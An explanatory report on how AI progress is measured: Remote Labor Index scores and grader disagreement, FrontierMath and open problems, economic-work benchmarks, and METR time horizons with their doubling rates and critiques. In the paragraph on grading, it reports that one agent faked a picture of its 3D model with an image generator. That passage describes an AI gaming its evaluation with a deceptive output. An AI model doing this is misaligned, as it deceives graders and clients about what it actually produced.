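Some of the rise may reflect better testing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and that their computers lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticize its work. If the 2.5% was too low, the true rise has been slower and the ten months is too short. But one model tested after the first improvements still scored only about 4%, so most of the later rise probably came from better models.

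The score also depends on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave two newer models 17.9% and 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly, so it would be useful for comparing them, but a date extrapolated from its scores would have been much too early. One agent used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice the fake.

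The 10 and 16 months are forecasts of a score on 240 freelance projects. Neither is a forecast of general AI.

### Why a finished benchmark doesn't finish the goal

A benchmark can include only tasks that its writers can describe and grade. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 needed problems whose answers they already knew, so that a computer could check an AI's answers. An AI that solves Tier 4 shows that it can answer very hard questions with known answers. Research mathematics also includes working on questions that nobody has answered and deciding which questions matter.

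In the month when Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, the same model solved 3% of the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, all of which were open when Epoch AI chose them. A higher rate on open problems followed in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 major open problems it had posed to a model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The success rate is therefore 9% if partial results count and 6% if they don't. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

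These percentages differ mostly because people chose different problems, spent different amounts on each and counted success differently. None of them measures how much of mathematics is complete. Mathematicians keep posing new problems, often because someone has solved an old one, so there is no fixed total to divide by. djbinder describes AI as already superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, which can be true at any of these success rates.

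Paid work is just as hard to list. Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks that are meant to represent economically valuable work done on a computer. In February 2026 the best scores were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents (from the company Mercor) | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
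| GDPval (from OpenAI) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

A person who was asked that month how far AI had come at office work could have answered 4% or 74% and cited a careful measurement for either figure. Task length doesn't explain the order of the scores, since scores were lower on the two-hour tasks than on the seven-hour ones. Experts had designed the two-hour tasks to be hard for AI models.

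The Remote Labor Index contains so much multimedia because its designers needed projects that an evaluator could judge by looking or listening. Each project also comes with a complete brief, so the agent never has to ask the client what they want. In most jobs, finding out what someone wants is a large part of the work. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that an AI with a high score on any of the three would be a better assistant but would not replace whole professions. People would do less of the work by hand and more planning, delegating and checking.

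Human level on these tests may not be 100% either. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fail to match the first on some projects, so an AI could be as good as a typical professional well before it reached 90%. It could also reach 100% and still be unable to do jobs the index leaves out.

### A measure with no total

METR's time horizon doesn't require a total because it is measured in hours and has no maximum. Researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run an AI model on each task about eight times and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

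*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models then had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

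#### Steady growth, uncertain hours

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

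Multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time and has only a small effect on forecast dates. If the horizons are 2.3 times too long, the forecast is 1.2 doublings too early, which is a little over four months at the recent rate.

Changing the tasks affects models unequally, so it can change the measured growth rate. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

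Horizon estimates for single models are noisy. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the prediction was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's 95% range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks included few long ones. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the January prediction, though it used different tasks.

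#### Choosing a threshold

To turn a horizon into a date, someone has to choose how many hours are enough. The next table shows how long it would take to reach four possible thresholds from 27 hours in November 2026, at the recent speed and at the slower speed measured in 2025.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months if doubling takes 3.6 months | Months if it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
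| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 | 67 |

Any of these thresholds is defensible. Few employees work for more than a month without anyone checking on them, which supports the second. A scientist may spend ten years on one question, which supports the fourth. Choosing a threshold requires guessing the total, as any percent-complete figure does, but an error matters less here. If the threshold is ten times too low, the projected date moves by only 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the recent speed, provided the growth continues.

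The threshold also includes a success rate. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, so a few faulty ones could distort the result.

#### Whether an hour is always the same size

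Counting doublings assumes that every doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to what METR assumes, which is reassuring for current models, but few tasks are long enough to show whether it holds for tasks that take months or years.

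The link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI may not hold at all outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing a piece of music. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't fit this kind of work.

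Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons are far too long even for AI research. Naam compared the companies' own data on how AI performs in their work with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For September 2026, the benchmarks implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

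The two kinds of figure are not fully comparable. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting an index of other benchmarks. Employees may also give an AI tasks that nobody could complete, though Naam addresses this objection. But the direction of the gap is plausible, because METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Newsroom America mentions that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

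If the internal figures are right and the 133-fold gap stays constant, every date for real research work moves later by seven doublings, or about 25 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmarks did between June and October. If so, that doubling time doesn't apply to real research work, and the table above can't be used to estimate when AI will be able to do it.

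METR is also trying to measure work that no program can check. On its test of how well models design new AI evaluations, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, according to Newsroom America. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.
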